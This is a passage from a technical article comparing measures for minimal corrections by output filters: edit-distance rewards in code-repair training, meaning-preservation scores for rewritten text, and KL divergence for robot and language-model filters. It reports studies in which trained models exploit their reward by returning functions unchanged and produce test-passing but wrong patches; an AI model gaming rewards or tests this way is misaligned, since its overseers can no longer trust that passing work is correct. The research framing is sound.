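where the mean and standard deviation s are those of the correct repairs in the same batch, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With β = 0.05, every correct repair earns at least 0.95. The penalty applies only when enough of the model's attempts at a program are correct, so the model learns to fix a fault before it learns to fix it neatly.

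The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on Python and Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A repair counts as minimal if it passes and makes no more line edits than the reference.

| Training | Python: passes | Python: minimal | Verilog: passes | Verilog: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for passing only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
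| Reward for passing with few edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding only the test result made over-editing much worse, especially in Verilog. Adding the edit penalty reversed this without lowering the pass rate, although a smaller model scored 1.5 points lower on Python than with the passing-only reward. The Verilog test may also overstate the method's benefit, because models inserted its faults in much the same way as those in the training data.

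Ke and colleagues admit that their edit cost, which is a ratio, treats changing 1 line in 3 like changing 10 lines in 30, although the second is probably more work to review. This flaw affects comparisons between programs, but not the reward. All the repairs in a batch start from the same faulty program, so its length cancels when the formula subtracts the mean and divides by s. However, the cancellation also makes the reward ignore the absolute size of the difference between repairs. If a batch contains two correct repairs, their rewards are about 0.987 and 0.963 whether they change 1 and 2 lines or 1 and 20.

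Zhong and colleagues multiply a score for building and passing tests by

1/(1 + 0.33 D_m/D_h).

D_m is the size of the model's edit and D_h is the size of the human developer's edit. Each is calculated as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). An edit as large as the developer's keeps 75% of its test score, and one ten times as large keeps 23%. On code written by Qwen3.5, this training cut Olmo3 7B's average normalised edit size from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised the share of edits that passed every test from 16.9% to 19.1%.

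It also taught the model to change too little. The trained model returned about 20% of functions unchanged, and it often failed to carry a renamed identifier through the code. The reward helps explain this, because a function earns 0.2 for building and 0.4 for still passing its old tests, and an unchanged function loses almost nothing for size. An unchanged function can therefore earn about 0.6, as much as a perfect edit with twice the developer's D.

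Developers can also build the preference into supervised training. Yang and colleagues give double weight to the tokens that a correct repair copies from the faulty program. With one model, this and two other changes to training raised the first-attempt pass rate on real Java bugs from 6.1% under ordinary fine-tuning to 10.1%, and cut the average distance from 93.5 characters to 80.7. With quadruple weight, the pass rate fell to 8.2% and the distance rose to 106.9, apparently because the model learned too little about the tokens it had to change.

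### When the smallest patch is wrong

Edit distance gives every symbol the same weight, regardless of its effect on the program, just as adding "not" to a sentence counts as a one-word change even though it reverses the meaning. This is most dangerous when the tests are weak. Suppose a function that should compute an average contains the line `return sum(xs) / 10`, and its only test uses a list of four numbers. Replacing `10` with `4` passes the test and changes one token. The correct repair replaces `10` with `len(xs)`, at a distance of four tokens, so a filter that minimises edit distance chooses the wrong repair.

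*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) distinguishes patches that repair only some failing inputs from patches that also break inputs that used to work. Replacing `10` with `4` breaks lists of ten, which the original line handled correctly.

In favor of edit distance, the *Program Repair* survey points out that small fixes are less likely to cater to special cases. A patch that kept the faulty line and added a separate rule for lists of four would be longer than the correct repair, so minimizing edit distance would rule it out. This argument applies to special cases that need extra code, but not to those a patch can handle by changing a single number.

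A patch's size is a poor guide to its correctness. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* examined 139 test-passing patches from older repair tools, of which 110 were wrong. Discarding the largest patches by syntax-tree distance until 56.3% of the wrong ones were gone would also have discarded at least two thirds of the correct ones. Correct patches hardly altered the steps the program took on tests it already passed, while wrong patches often did. A filter based on this difference, with some extra generated tests, removed the same 56.3% of wrong patches and no correct ones. The study looked for one size limit for all bugs, so edit distance might still be useful for ranking the patches for a single bug.

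Current models still write many patches that pass tests but are wrong. In *BRIEF* (2026), a repair system using GPT-6-Luna produced 336 patches that passed the developers' tests, and 80 were incorrect. Tests that check only for a crash are even weaker. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 patches that were written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and stopped an operating system from crashing. Seven changed the right functions but left the underlying cause in place, and 14 had little or nothing in common with the real fix. The remedy is better tests. In the averaging example, a second test with a list of three numbers would rule out the constant 4.

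Other faults need a large repair. Suppose a programmer has copied a wrong tax calculation into five functions, and a test fails for one of them. The smallest passing patch corrects that copy and leaves four wrong. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) lists such partial repairs, where the model makes only some of the coordinated changes a bug needs, among the common errors of language models. Correcting all five copies takes five edits. Moving the calculation into one shared function takes many more, but the next change to the tax rules would need only one.

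Edit distance also overstates how much a program changes when code is moved. Swapping two neighbouring 20-line blocks that have no lines in common counts as 40 line edits, although every line survives. Zhu and colleagues exclude restructuring from their study for a similar reason, since a developer who wants code restructured wants broad rewriting. If a filter always selected the shorter patch, a badly organised program would keep being patched and never be reorganised.

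## Edit distance and meaning in rewritten text

A good test can catch a small patch that makes a program do the wrong thing. Prose has no such tests, so a filter that minimises edits can easily change what a text means. The table shows three rewrites of "The wiring is safe" and their edit distances in words.

| Rewrite | Word edits | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The wiring is not safe." | 1 | Reversed |
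| "The wiring may be safe." | 2 | Less certain |
| "There is no danger from the wiring." | 7 | Almost none |

Edit distance can miss changes in meaning whether it counts letters or words. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example "The cat sat on a mat". "The mat sat on a cat" is 2 letter edits away and "My cat sat on a rug" is 6, so the nonsensical sentence counts as closer. Both are 2 word edits away.

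### Measures of meaning

Embedding similarity compares texts through an encoder, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. For embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This handles paraphrases much better than edit distance does, but *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that the score depends on the encoder and on how it combines the numbers for individual tokens. Sentences about the same subject also tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most encoders failed a simple test in which a paraphrase should have scored much higher than a negated sentence.

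BERTScore compares texts using an embedding for each token that reflects its context. The recall, R, is the average similarity between each token in the original and the most similar token in the rewrite. The precision, P, is the same average with the two texts swapped. The usual score is 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose a filter inserts "not" into a four-token sentence. If all four original tokens match perfectly, recall (R) is 1. If the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.7, precision (P) is (4 + 0.7)/5 = 0.94, and the score is 0.97. An added word lowers the score less in a longer sentence.

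Real scores show the same weakness. *SITAR* (2026) examines four speech transcripts that each lost a single "not", or one word in 19, and BERTScore rated them between 0.951 and 0.987. One error reversed whether the speaker would attend a meeting, and another reversed only whether the speaker was free for lunch. BERTScore rated the attendance error as slightly smaller, while the edit rate was the same for both. *FinNuE* (2025) finds that BERTScore is also largely insensitive to the size of numbers in financial text, and that an encoder trained on such text does hardly any better. A filter that used BERTScore to correct a drug dose could treat a tenfold error as a tiny change.

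An entailment check uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another. To test for equal meaning, it has to run in both directions. "The wiring in the kitchen and hall is safe" implies "The wiring in the hall is safe", so a check in that direction alone would not detect that the second sentence leaves out the kitchen.

*LexFlip* (2026) compares these measures on French legal sentences, with edits such as deleting a negation, swapping "before" and "after", or multiplying an amount by ten. One version of BERTScore gave the altered sentences 0.982 on average, compared with 1.000 for identical sentences and 0.193 for unrelated ones. Two-way entailment ranked 93.3% of items correctly but gave identical sentences an average of only 0.78. A filter that required a score of 0.9 would therefore reject many unchanged texts. The designer could avoid this by comparing each rewrite's score with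 the score the original gets when compared with itself.

The remaining option is to ask people or a language model whether the meaning has changed. Both can take context and consequences into account, but people are slow and often disagree, and a model's answer can depend on which text comes first.

Edit distance remains useful for predicting how much work a text will need. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used records of people revising text suggested by a model. Edit distance had a correlation of 0.59 with editing time. BERTScore, which should fall as editing time rises, had a correlation of −0.47. A version of edit distance that gave more weight to factual corrections and changes of meaning reached 0.69.

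### Confined and free rewriting

A filter for abusive messages can edit only the offensive words or rewrite the whole sentence. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared these approaches on 60 harmful English inputs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, rewrote each input once each way. For the confined version, Park listed the harmful words in the prompt and told the model to rewrite only those. For the free version, Park asked for a respectful sentence that kept the original meaning as far as possible.

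The same 31 annotators judged every pair without knowing which method had produced which rewrite. Park counted each input towards the option with the most votes, or as undecided if the vote was tied or "no clear difference" won.

| Inputs | Free rewrite preferred | Confined rewrite preferred | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Mild | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 39 | 15 | 6 |

When the annotators chose the free rewrite, their most common reason was that the confined one had left harm in place (36%). When they chose the confined rewrite, it was most often because the free one had changed too much (42%).

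One input called someone a waste of space and added a swear word. The confined rewrite removed the swear word but kept the insult. The free one was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", and 25 of the 31 annotators preferred it. Another input called someone a liar and a fraud. The free rewrite offered to clear up a possible misunderstanding, which the original had never suggested, and 23 annotators preferred the confined version. In a third case, the confined rewrite turned a criticism into praise by changing one word, from "dumb comment" to "thoughtful comment".

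Leaving harm in place violates a filter's constraint, which is a separate problem from changing the text too much. A filter that enforced its constraint would discard the rewrite that still called someone a waste of space before comparing any distances. The annotators' overall preference for free rewrites therefore doesn't show that people would prefer larger edits if both rewrites were equally harmless.

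The gap between strong and mild inputs is too large to be chance within this sample, but it may not hold elsewhere. Half the inputs came from a public dataset, where Park counted hate speech as strong and other offensive language as mild. Park wrote or selected the other half and assigned their labels, which nobody checked independently. All the rewrites came from one small model, and a better one might not have turned "dumb" into "thoughtful". The confined prompt also made two changes at once, identifying the harmful words and restricting the edits. A deployed filter would have to find those words itself and would sometimes miss them.

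Automatic scores could favour either method. On the 30 inputs from the public dataset, confined rewrites had a higher average BERTScore (0.911 against 0.862), but free rewrites reduced a toxicity classifier's score by more (0.527 against 0.424). Park combined the two measures as

λ × toxicity reduction + (1 − λ) × similarity,

and counted how often the confined rewrite won at different values of λ.

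| Weight on toxicity, λ | Confined rewrite wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% |
| 0.4 | 43.3% |
| 0.6 | 30.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.7% |
| 1 | 23.3% |

The average scores imply that the methods tie when λ is about 0.32. Equal weights don't give the measures equal influence, because the average gap in toxicity reduction is about twice the gap in similarity. The designer of a safety filter for a car has the same problem when adding changes in steering to changes in braking.

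As judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also preferred free rewrites overall, but neither reproduced the difference between strong and mild inputs. Apart from that overall preference, their agreement with the annotators on individual inputs was close to chance.

### How sure a claim sounds

A rewrite can keep the subject and conclusion of a sentence but change how certain it sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this certainty distortion. In one of their examples, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong illness.

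Belem and colleagues asked two models to change the certainty of scientific findings and as little else as possible. The models made a median of 3 to 4 word edits to make a finding less certain and 2 to make it more certain. The median cosine similarity between the original and altered versions was close to 1. These rewrites would score as almost perfect on both edit distance and embedding similarity.

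Classifiers trained to score the certainty of one text at a time also missed many of the increases. When "suggested" became "strongly support" in one finding, the score rose only from 0.997 to 0.999. Comparing the two texts directly worked much better. GPT-5.4-mini, given both texts and reasoning step by step, detected 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. It also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain.

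Belem and colleagues then used this kind of comparison to test five models on ordinary rewriting tasks. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

| Task | Lowest of five models | Highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewrite it as newspaper text | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24.3% | 38.3% |
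| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the radiology findings, the effect grew as a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of findings after one round and 40% after five. A filter that keeps rewriting a text until the text passes a check could cause the same drift.

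The exact percentages are uncertain, because people agree only weakly about which of two texts sounds more certain (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the model judge was closer to the average human opinion than a typical person was, so the general pattern is credible.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original degree of certainty reduced distortion in scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias towards confidence but left many individual errors.

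A model that paraphrases a text can replace any word, including those that express doubt. A filter that edits only the forbidden part leaves "may" and "perhaps" unchanged elsewhere. This is a good reason to limit edits, even though edit distance doesn't measure changes in certainty.

Asking a model to make few edits isn't a reliable way to limit them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits or correct only grammar, the models produced versions whose embeddings were further from the drafts than those of the students' own revisions. One student had written that the perks of such cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits,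 and deleted "perhaps". Since embeddings are a poor guide to meaning, examples like this are stronger evidence than the measured distances.

### Correcting false statements

A filter that corrects a false statement has to change its meaning, so the aim is to preserve everything else. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed an early way to score how well an edit does this. Their system searches the web for evidence about a passage and edits any part that the evidence contradicts. It rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

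They measured success by how much of the edited passage the evidence supported and how much of the original survived. A score for support alone would be easy to exploit, because an editor could replace the passage with a copy of the evidence. Their preservation score for an original x and a revision y is

I(x,y) × max(1 − Lev(x,y)/length(x), 0).

Lev is the edit distance in characters. I is 1 if a human judge decides that the revision completely preserves the original intent, and 0 otherwise. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences. All figures are percentages.

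| Passages | Supported before editing | EFEC: supported, preserved | RARR: supported, preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 | 48.3, 10.4 | 43.4, 83.1 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 | 51.7, 3.8 | 31.5, 84.6 |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2 | 48.7, 23.7 | 28.3, 78.1 |

EFEC's output had more support in all three cases, but often because it dropped sentences or reduced a whole passage to one. Much of the apparently severe trade-off between support and preservation in the table came from the editing models. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence fully supported them, the preservation score was still 88%.

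Small edits caused problems when one statement depended on another. According to one passage, Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found evidence that he has four and changed the number but not the conclusion. The edit was as small as possible, but it made the passage contradict itself.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests this problem in synthetic research papers. In one of them, the edit reduced a collection of documents from 215 to 80, which also made phrases such as "medium-scale" and "a few hundred items" wrong. The benchmark records which sentences state the changed fact, which depend on it and which should stay the same. In the hardest cases, where a sentence depended on the fact without repeating it or using a standard label, five language-model systems correctly updated between 14.8% and 70.5% of sentences. Kruthof also found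 descriptions that depend on a number in 37.2% of 199 recent papers on language models and related subjects, so the problem also arises in real papers.

Other recent work scores preservation claim by claim. *FactCorrector* (2026) reports that its system corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims in long answers but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. Edit distance would combine the useful and harmful changes into one number. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) separates lost facts from added ones in doctors' replies that models edited to sound more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.5% of the original facts, while three other models lost 20 to 22%. About 9.5% of the facts in Gemini's versions were additions, which can be as dangerous as lost facts in medical advice.

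Simple edit counts still help detect needless changes. *CLFEC* (2026) counts edits to Chinese text that contains no errors, where the correct number is zero. One system built on DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) measures the share of a document that is kept word for word. It also counts the separate blocks a reviewer has to approve, so ten scattered one-word replacements need ten times as many approvals as one rewritten paragraph.

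### Rules that combine meaning and edit distance

Since edit distance can't detect a reversed meaning and measures of meaning often tolerate needless changes, it is natural to combine them. One way is to add them together with weights. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, choose among possible corrections of a claim by the score

λ × support from the evidence + (1 − λ) × closeness to the original.

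An entailment model estimates support, and closeness depends on the longest sequence of words that the original and the rewrite share. The error analysis includes the false claim "The Giver is a TV show". Left unchanged, the claim scored 0.975 for support and 1 for closeness. The correct version, "The Giver is a film", scored 0.997 for support and 0.767 for closeness. With equal weights, the totals are 0.988 and 0.882, so the rule keeps the false claim. The correct version gets the higher total only if λ, the weight on support, is above 0.91.

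A threshold rule avoids trading truth for closeness. Let M(p,q) measure how well the rewrite q preserves the meaning of the original p. The filter chooses the q with the fewest edits such that

q is in the allowed set and M(p,q) ≥ τ.

RARR's preservation score includes a judgement, either 0 or 1, of whether a revision keeps the original's intent. Any revision that changes the intent scores zero, and the rest rank higher the smaller their edit distance is relative to the original's length.

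A threshold is only as reliable as the checker that applies it. In the *Giver* example, a filter that required a support score of 0.95 would accept both versions and then keep the false one, because the false one needs no edits. Only a threshold between 0.975 and 0.997 would give the right answer, and nobody could know that in advance.

BERTScore is especially unsuitable as M. The transcripts in *SITAR* that had lost a "not" scored at least 0.951, while the free rewrites in Park's study averaged 0.862. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but a threshold high enough to reject the reversed sentences would probably reject most of the rewrites that people preferred and accept little except near copies. Two-way entailment would catch more reversals but still miss some, and it might miss a change from "is" to "may be" unless the designer added a separate check for certainty.

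Even with perfect checkers, a rule that picks the true sentence with the fewest edits can choose a less useful correction. Santra and colleagues' system corrected "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to "LinkedIn is not based in Spain", which takes one word edit. "LinkedIn is based in the United States" is also true and more useful, but it takes three. Adding "not" makes many false statements true with a single edit. A threshold on similarity to the original wouldn't help, since both corrections contradict the original. The designer has to add a requirement based on the sentence's purpose, such as that it must say where the company is based.

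With abusive text, it can be impossible to satisfy both the constraint and the meaning threshold. Calling someone a waste of space is harmful because of what it means, so any rewrite that passed a strict two-way entailment check would still be an insult. If the filter only had to preserve the complaint that the person isn't contributing, the free rewrite in Park's study would pass.

A more workable rule therefore applies the threshold to individual claims. The filter lists the claims that the constraint doesn't affect. A rewrite passes if it keeps each of these at its original level of certainty and updates anything that depended on a corrected claim. The filter then chooses the passing rewrite with the fewest edits. This rule would reject "thoughtful comment" because it loses the criticism, and the edited Homer Simpson passage because its conclusion no longer follows.

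The designer still faces a trade-off in choosing which claims to protect. Protecting more of them leaves fewer acceptable rewrites, and sometimes none, in which case the filter has to drop a requirement, ask a person or refuse. Current models also make mistakes at each step, as the scores for preserving correct claims and updating dependent sentences show. For a radiology report, where a lost "possibly" could change a patient's treatment, a designer might protect every claim and send the difficult cases to a doctor. For an insulting message, it may be enough to protect the main complaint and accept a freer rewrite.

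## Where the measures agree and where they choose differently

The choice of measure sometimes makes no difference even when the filter has several corrections to choose from, because one measure is a multiple of another. In other cases, a small change on one measure at least limits the loss on another.

### When KL divergence is an action distance

Suppose a robot draws its commands from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and a filter shifts the mean by d while leaving Σ unchanged. The KL divergence is then

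½dᵀΣ⁻¹d,

which is half the squared action distance with weights W = Σ⁻¹. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives the general formula, which has extra terms if the covariance changes too. The less the policy varies in some direction, the more a shift in that direction costs.

Suppose the two-speed robot's commands have standard deviations of 1 metre per second forward and 0.5 sideways, which gives weights of 1 and 4. If the average command has to satisfy u1 − u2 ≤ 1, minimising KL divergence moves the mean from (2, 0) to (1.2, 0.2), and the resulting divergence is 0.4 nats. The weighted quadratic programme and exponential tilting both make the same correction. Tilting does so because multiplying a Gaussian by e^(−λa·u) shifts its mean by −λΣa and leaves its covariance unchanged.

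For the robot with the sliding load, this correction also loses the least task value, because its Q happens to have the same weights. Some policies are designed to produce this match. If a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ sets how random it is, and Q is quadratic, the KL divergence of a shift equals its value loss divided by τ. But engineers often add randomness only so that a robot explores during training, and then the weights need not match. If the standard deviations were swapped, the weights would be 4 and 1, and the correction with the lowest KL divergence would lose 1.3 in value instead of 0.4.

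The match also depends on the constraint applying to the average command. With the mean exactly on the limit, half of the robot's commands still break the rule. Banning every such command requires conditioning the Gaussian on the limit, which cuts off the part beyond it. The resulting distribution diverges from the original by 1.68 nats.

Total variation ranks shifts between Gaussians with the same covariance in the same order as KL divergence. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which trains image generators, uses the formula 2Φ(r/2) − 1 for total variation, where r is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. KL divergence is r²/2, so a limit on either measure is equivalent to a limit on the other. For the robot's shift, r is 0.89 and the total variation is 0.35.

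*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* links a KL limit to a distance limit for robot arms that learn with human help. The learned policy is allowed to differ from the operator's average action by at most a distance proportional to the spread of the operator's actions. If those actions vary twice as much in one situation as in another, the robot may move twice as far from their average. The paper presents this distance limit as a consequence of the KL limit, but its algebra supports the converse, that a policy within the distance limit also meets the KL limit.

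A weaker form of the link holds when the corrected policy is deterministic. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) compares a very narrow Gaussian with a standard normal one. The KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means plus a constant, which grows without limit as the Gaussian narrows. KL divergence can therefore still rank single actions, but its absolute size is meaningless.

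None of this applies to distances between a network's parameters. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) corrects training updates that would break a constraint. It shows that projecting by KL divergence and by straight-line distance can make training stop at different points, and neither is always better.

### Bounds on lost value

An action value is Lipschitz with constant L if changing the action by a distance r changes the value by at most Lr. A correction of size r therefore lowers the value by at most Lr. For random policies, *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) proves a similar bound, with r replaced by a distance between the two policies' action distributions.

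This bound limits the loss but does not rank the corrections. Near the robot's proposal, L is about 2.06, which gives a bound of 1.46 for the nearest command, (1.5, 0.5), and 1.70 for (1.2, 0.2). The actual losses are 0.625 and 0.4, so the nearest command has the lower bound but the higher loss.

KL divergence limits the loss of any score that has a finite range R. Two distributions with a total variation of TV differ in where they put that share of the probability, and moving it can lose at most R per unit. Pinsker's inequality then relates total variation to KL divergence:

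loss ≤ R·TV ≤ R√(KL/2).

Le uses this to ask when a JSON field name that contains an instruction keeps its advantage over a neutral name after a grammar rule is applied. For a score between 0 and 1, the advantage is certain to survive if it is larger than the sum of √(KL/2) for the two names. If the KL is 0.02 nats for each name, each term is 0.1, so any advantage above 0.2 is certain to survive. Le did not measure these quantities in the experiments.

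Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, because its upper bound on total variation is then at least 1, the maximum possible value. Under a ban, this happens when the uncorrected model's probability of following the rule, P, is below 13.5%. The total variation between the model's original outputs and its outputs conditioned on following the rule is exactly 1 − P, so a designer who knows P doesn't need the inequality.

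Over many steps, the losses add up. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give a bound on the total for a filter on a self-parking car. If no action is better or worse than the policy's average by more than ε, and γ is the factor that discounts each later reward, the loss is at most

√2·γε√KL/(1 − γ)²,

where KL is the largest divergence in any state. With γ = 0.99 and 0.02 nats, this is 1,980ε, although no policy could lose more than 100ε. A more direct argument gives a better result. The original policy's actions are neither better nor worse than its own average, so the corrected policy loses at most 2ε·TV per step. Summing with the discount gives ε√(2KL)/(1 − γ), or 20ε here. Both bounds need a finite KL divergence. A filter that outputs one trajectory, as Jun and Joa's does, is infinitely far from a continuous distribution, so neither covers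 it.

Edit distance gives no useful bound on how much a correction changes an output's value unless the designer assumes something about how edits affect meaning. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) calls the Lipschitz assumption indispensable, because a small distance doesn't limit the change in a value that can change abruptly. In text, changing one word can lower the score from its maximum to its minimum.

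### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to contact Dr Marsh. The model has four possible replies, and a rule forbids one of them, A, because it contains a private phone number.

| Reply | Text | Probability | Task value | Word edits from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "You can reach Dr Marsh on 555-0142." | 0.60 | 10 | 0 |
| B | "Dr Marsh's contact details are on the public contact page." | 0.25 | 6 | 9 |
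| C | "You can reach Dr Marsh through the office switchboard on 555-0100." | 0.10 | 9 | 5 |
| D | "You can reach Dr Marsh on." | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |

Without a filter, the expected value is 8.5. The filter can redraw whenever the model writes A, which conditions the distribution on the allowed replies. It can also replace A with the nearest reply, D, or with the most valuable one, C.

| Rule | B, C, D | KL divergence (nats) | Expected words changed | Expected value | Total variation |
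|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the allowed replies | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.92 | 4.2 | 6.25 | 0.6 |
| Replace A with D | 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Replace A with C | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 1.36 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 0.6 |

Each rule does best on the measure it minimises. Conditioning has the lowest KL divergence possible under the ban, but changes the most words. Replacing A with D changes the fewest words, and the usual answer becomes an unfinished sentence. The loss of 4.8 is the largest possible with a total variation of 0.6, since the values have a range of 8 and 8 × 0.6 = 4.8.

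Replacing A with C gives the highest value of any rule that leaves allowed replies unchanged. A filter that always returned C would score 9, more than the unfiltered model, but it would also replace B and D. Its KL divergence would be 2.3 nats.

### Expected edits as a transport cost

Edit distance compares two texts, so a filter needs another step to compare two distributions. Optimal transport supplies it. A transport plan lists how much probability γ(y,y′) to move from each reply y to each reply y′, so that the original distribution turns into the corrected one. If c(y,y′) is the cost of changing y into y′, the plan costs

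Σ γ(y,y′)c(y,y′),

and the optimal-transport cost is the smallest total that any plan can achieve. When c is a distance, this is also called the Wasserstein distance.

Here c is the number of word edits. Conditioning moves 0.375 of the probability from A to B, 0.15 to C and 0.075 to D, which takes 0.375 × 9 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.075 × 1 = 4.2 word edits on average. The probability already on B, C and D can stay where it is, because changing A into B and then B into C takes at least as many edits as changing A into C directly.

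*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the transport cost equals the total variation when every change has a cost of 1, whatever its size. The three rules tie under this cost because each moves only the 0.60 from A.

The two measures can differ greatly. If a filter changes one reply in 1,000, but changes 1,000 words in it, the total variation is 0.001 and the expected number of edits per reply is 1. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) repeats a similar example, in which the probability of a difference approaches zero while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1.

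Transport costs also restore a bound on lost value. If the value is Lipschitz with constant L, the expected value changes by at most L times the transport cost. This is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality, which *Value-Preserving Action Quantization* (2026) uses for controllers. For the four replies, L must be at least 8 per word, because deleting the number lowers the value by 8. The bound for replacing A with C is then 8 × 3.0 = 24, but the actual loss is 0.6.

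A designer can improve the bound by giving more weight to edits that matter. *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) shows that edit distance with unequal weights is still a true distance if the weights of the single operations are consistent. For example, deleting a number must not have a higher weight than replacing it with a word and then deleting the word. If deleting a number has a weight of 6 and replacing one number with another has a weight of 1, D is at a distance of 6 and C is still at 5, so the filter picks C.

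The same method also works on whole documents. *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport* (2025) compares them by how closely their sentences can be matched.

### Changing one number at a time

The nearest-edit rule picks D only if D needs fewer than five edits. If D needed six, perhaps because the filter also had to repair the grammar, the rule would pick C, as the value rule does.

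If D were worth more than 6.9, replacing A with D would give a higher expected value than conditioning, because conditioning often produces B. If D were worth more than 9, it would be the best reply, and the edit and value rules would both select it. Conditioning would still spread the probability over all three replies and have the lowest KL divergence, because KL divergence doesn't depend on the values.

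Of the two replacement rules, the one that uses the likelier reply has the lower KL divergence. C and D have a combined probability of 0.15. If D's share rises above half of that, replacing A with D has the lower KL divergence, even though D is no more useful than before.

If the model writes A only 6% of the time and the other replies keep their proportions, the KL divergences fall to 0.062 nats for conditioning, 0.067 for replacing A with C and 0.073 for replacing it with D. The rules look almost the same by this measure, but the person still receives either a working phone number or an unfinished sentence each time the filter intervenes. For rare violations, a designer should therefore look at the value lost per intervention as well as the average.

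### Three filters for a parking car

Jun and Joa's experiments compare similar choices on a simulated car. At each step, the policy outputs four routes, one to each of four parking places, with a probability for each route and some spread around it. One filter stays close to the most likely route. Another corrects all four routes separately and follows the one with the highest predicted reward. Jun and Joa's own filter minimises KL divergence, which for a single trajectory means choosing the allowed trajectory with the highest probability density under the combined distribution of all four routes.

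They ran each filter from 50 starting positions in two layouts, one of which had a wall blocking the most likely routes. The table gives the results when the filters planned two seconds ahead.

| Filter | Wall: parked | Wall: average return | Open: parked | Open: average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the likeliest route | 0 of 50 | 213 | 50 of 50 | 382 |
| Highest predicted reward | 0 of 50 | 271 | 17 of 50 | 345 |
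| Lowest KL divergence | 50 of 50 | 366 | 49 of 50 | 360 |

None of the filters let the car crash. With the wall in place, the nearest-route filter kept the car close to a route it could not finish, and the car stopped. The KL filter could move to another route because the policy had also given that route some probability. In the open layout, where the most likely route was usable, the nearest-route filter scored slightly higher by staying close to it.

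The low scores for predicted reward are weak evidence against value loss as a measure. That filter added up rewards for only two seconds, and Jun and Joa point out that this omits later consequences a full value function would include. The planning horizon also affected the nearest-route filter, which never parked in either layout when it planned one second ahead, while the KL filter still parked 98 times out of 100.

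The KL filter was also faster because it solves one problem instead of four. In the layout with the wall, it took about 80 milliseconds per step, compared with 237 for the reward filter. However, its solver finds only local optima, and Jun and Joa don't guarantee that an allowed trajectory will exist at the next step.

### Practical tests

A designer can run the nominal policy several times on the same input to see whether its outputs vary. If it always writes A, then A has a probability of 1 and every correction has an infinite KL divergence, so KL divergence can't rank them. The designer may still be able to use the probabilities that the model computed before choosing. If the outputs vary, the choice of measure depends on whether anyone relies on their proportions. An intruder can learn a security robot's habits over many nights, so conditioning is worthwhile there despite its drawbacks.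 Someone who asks once for Dr Marsh's number sees only one reply and has little reason to care how often other people get B.

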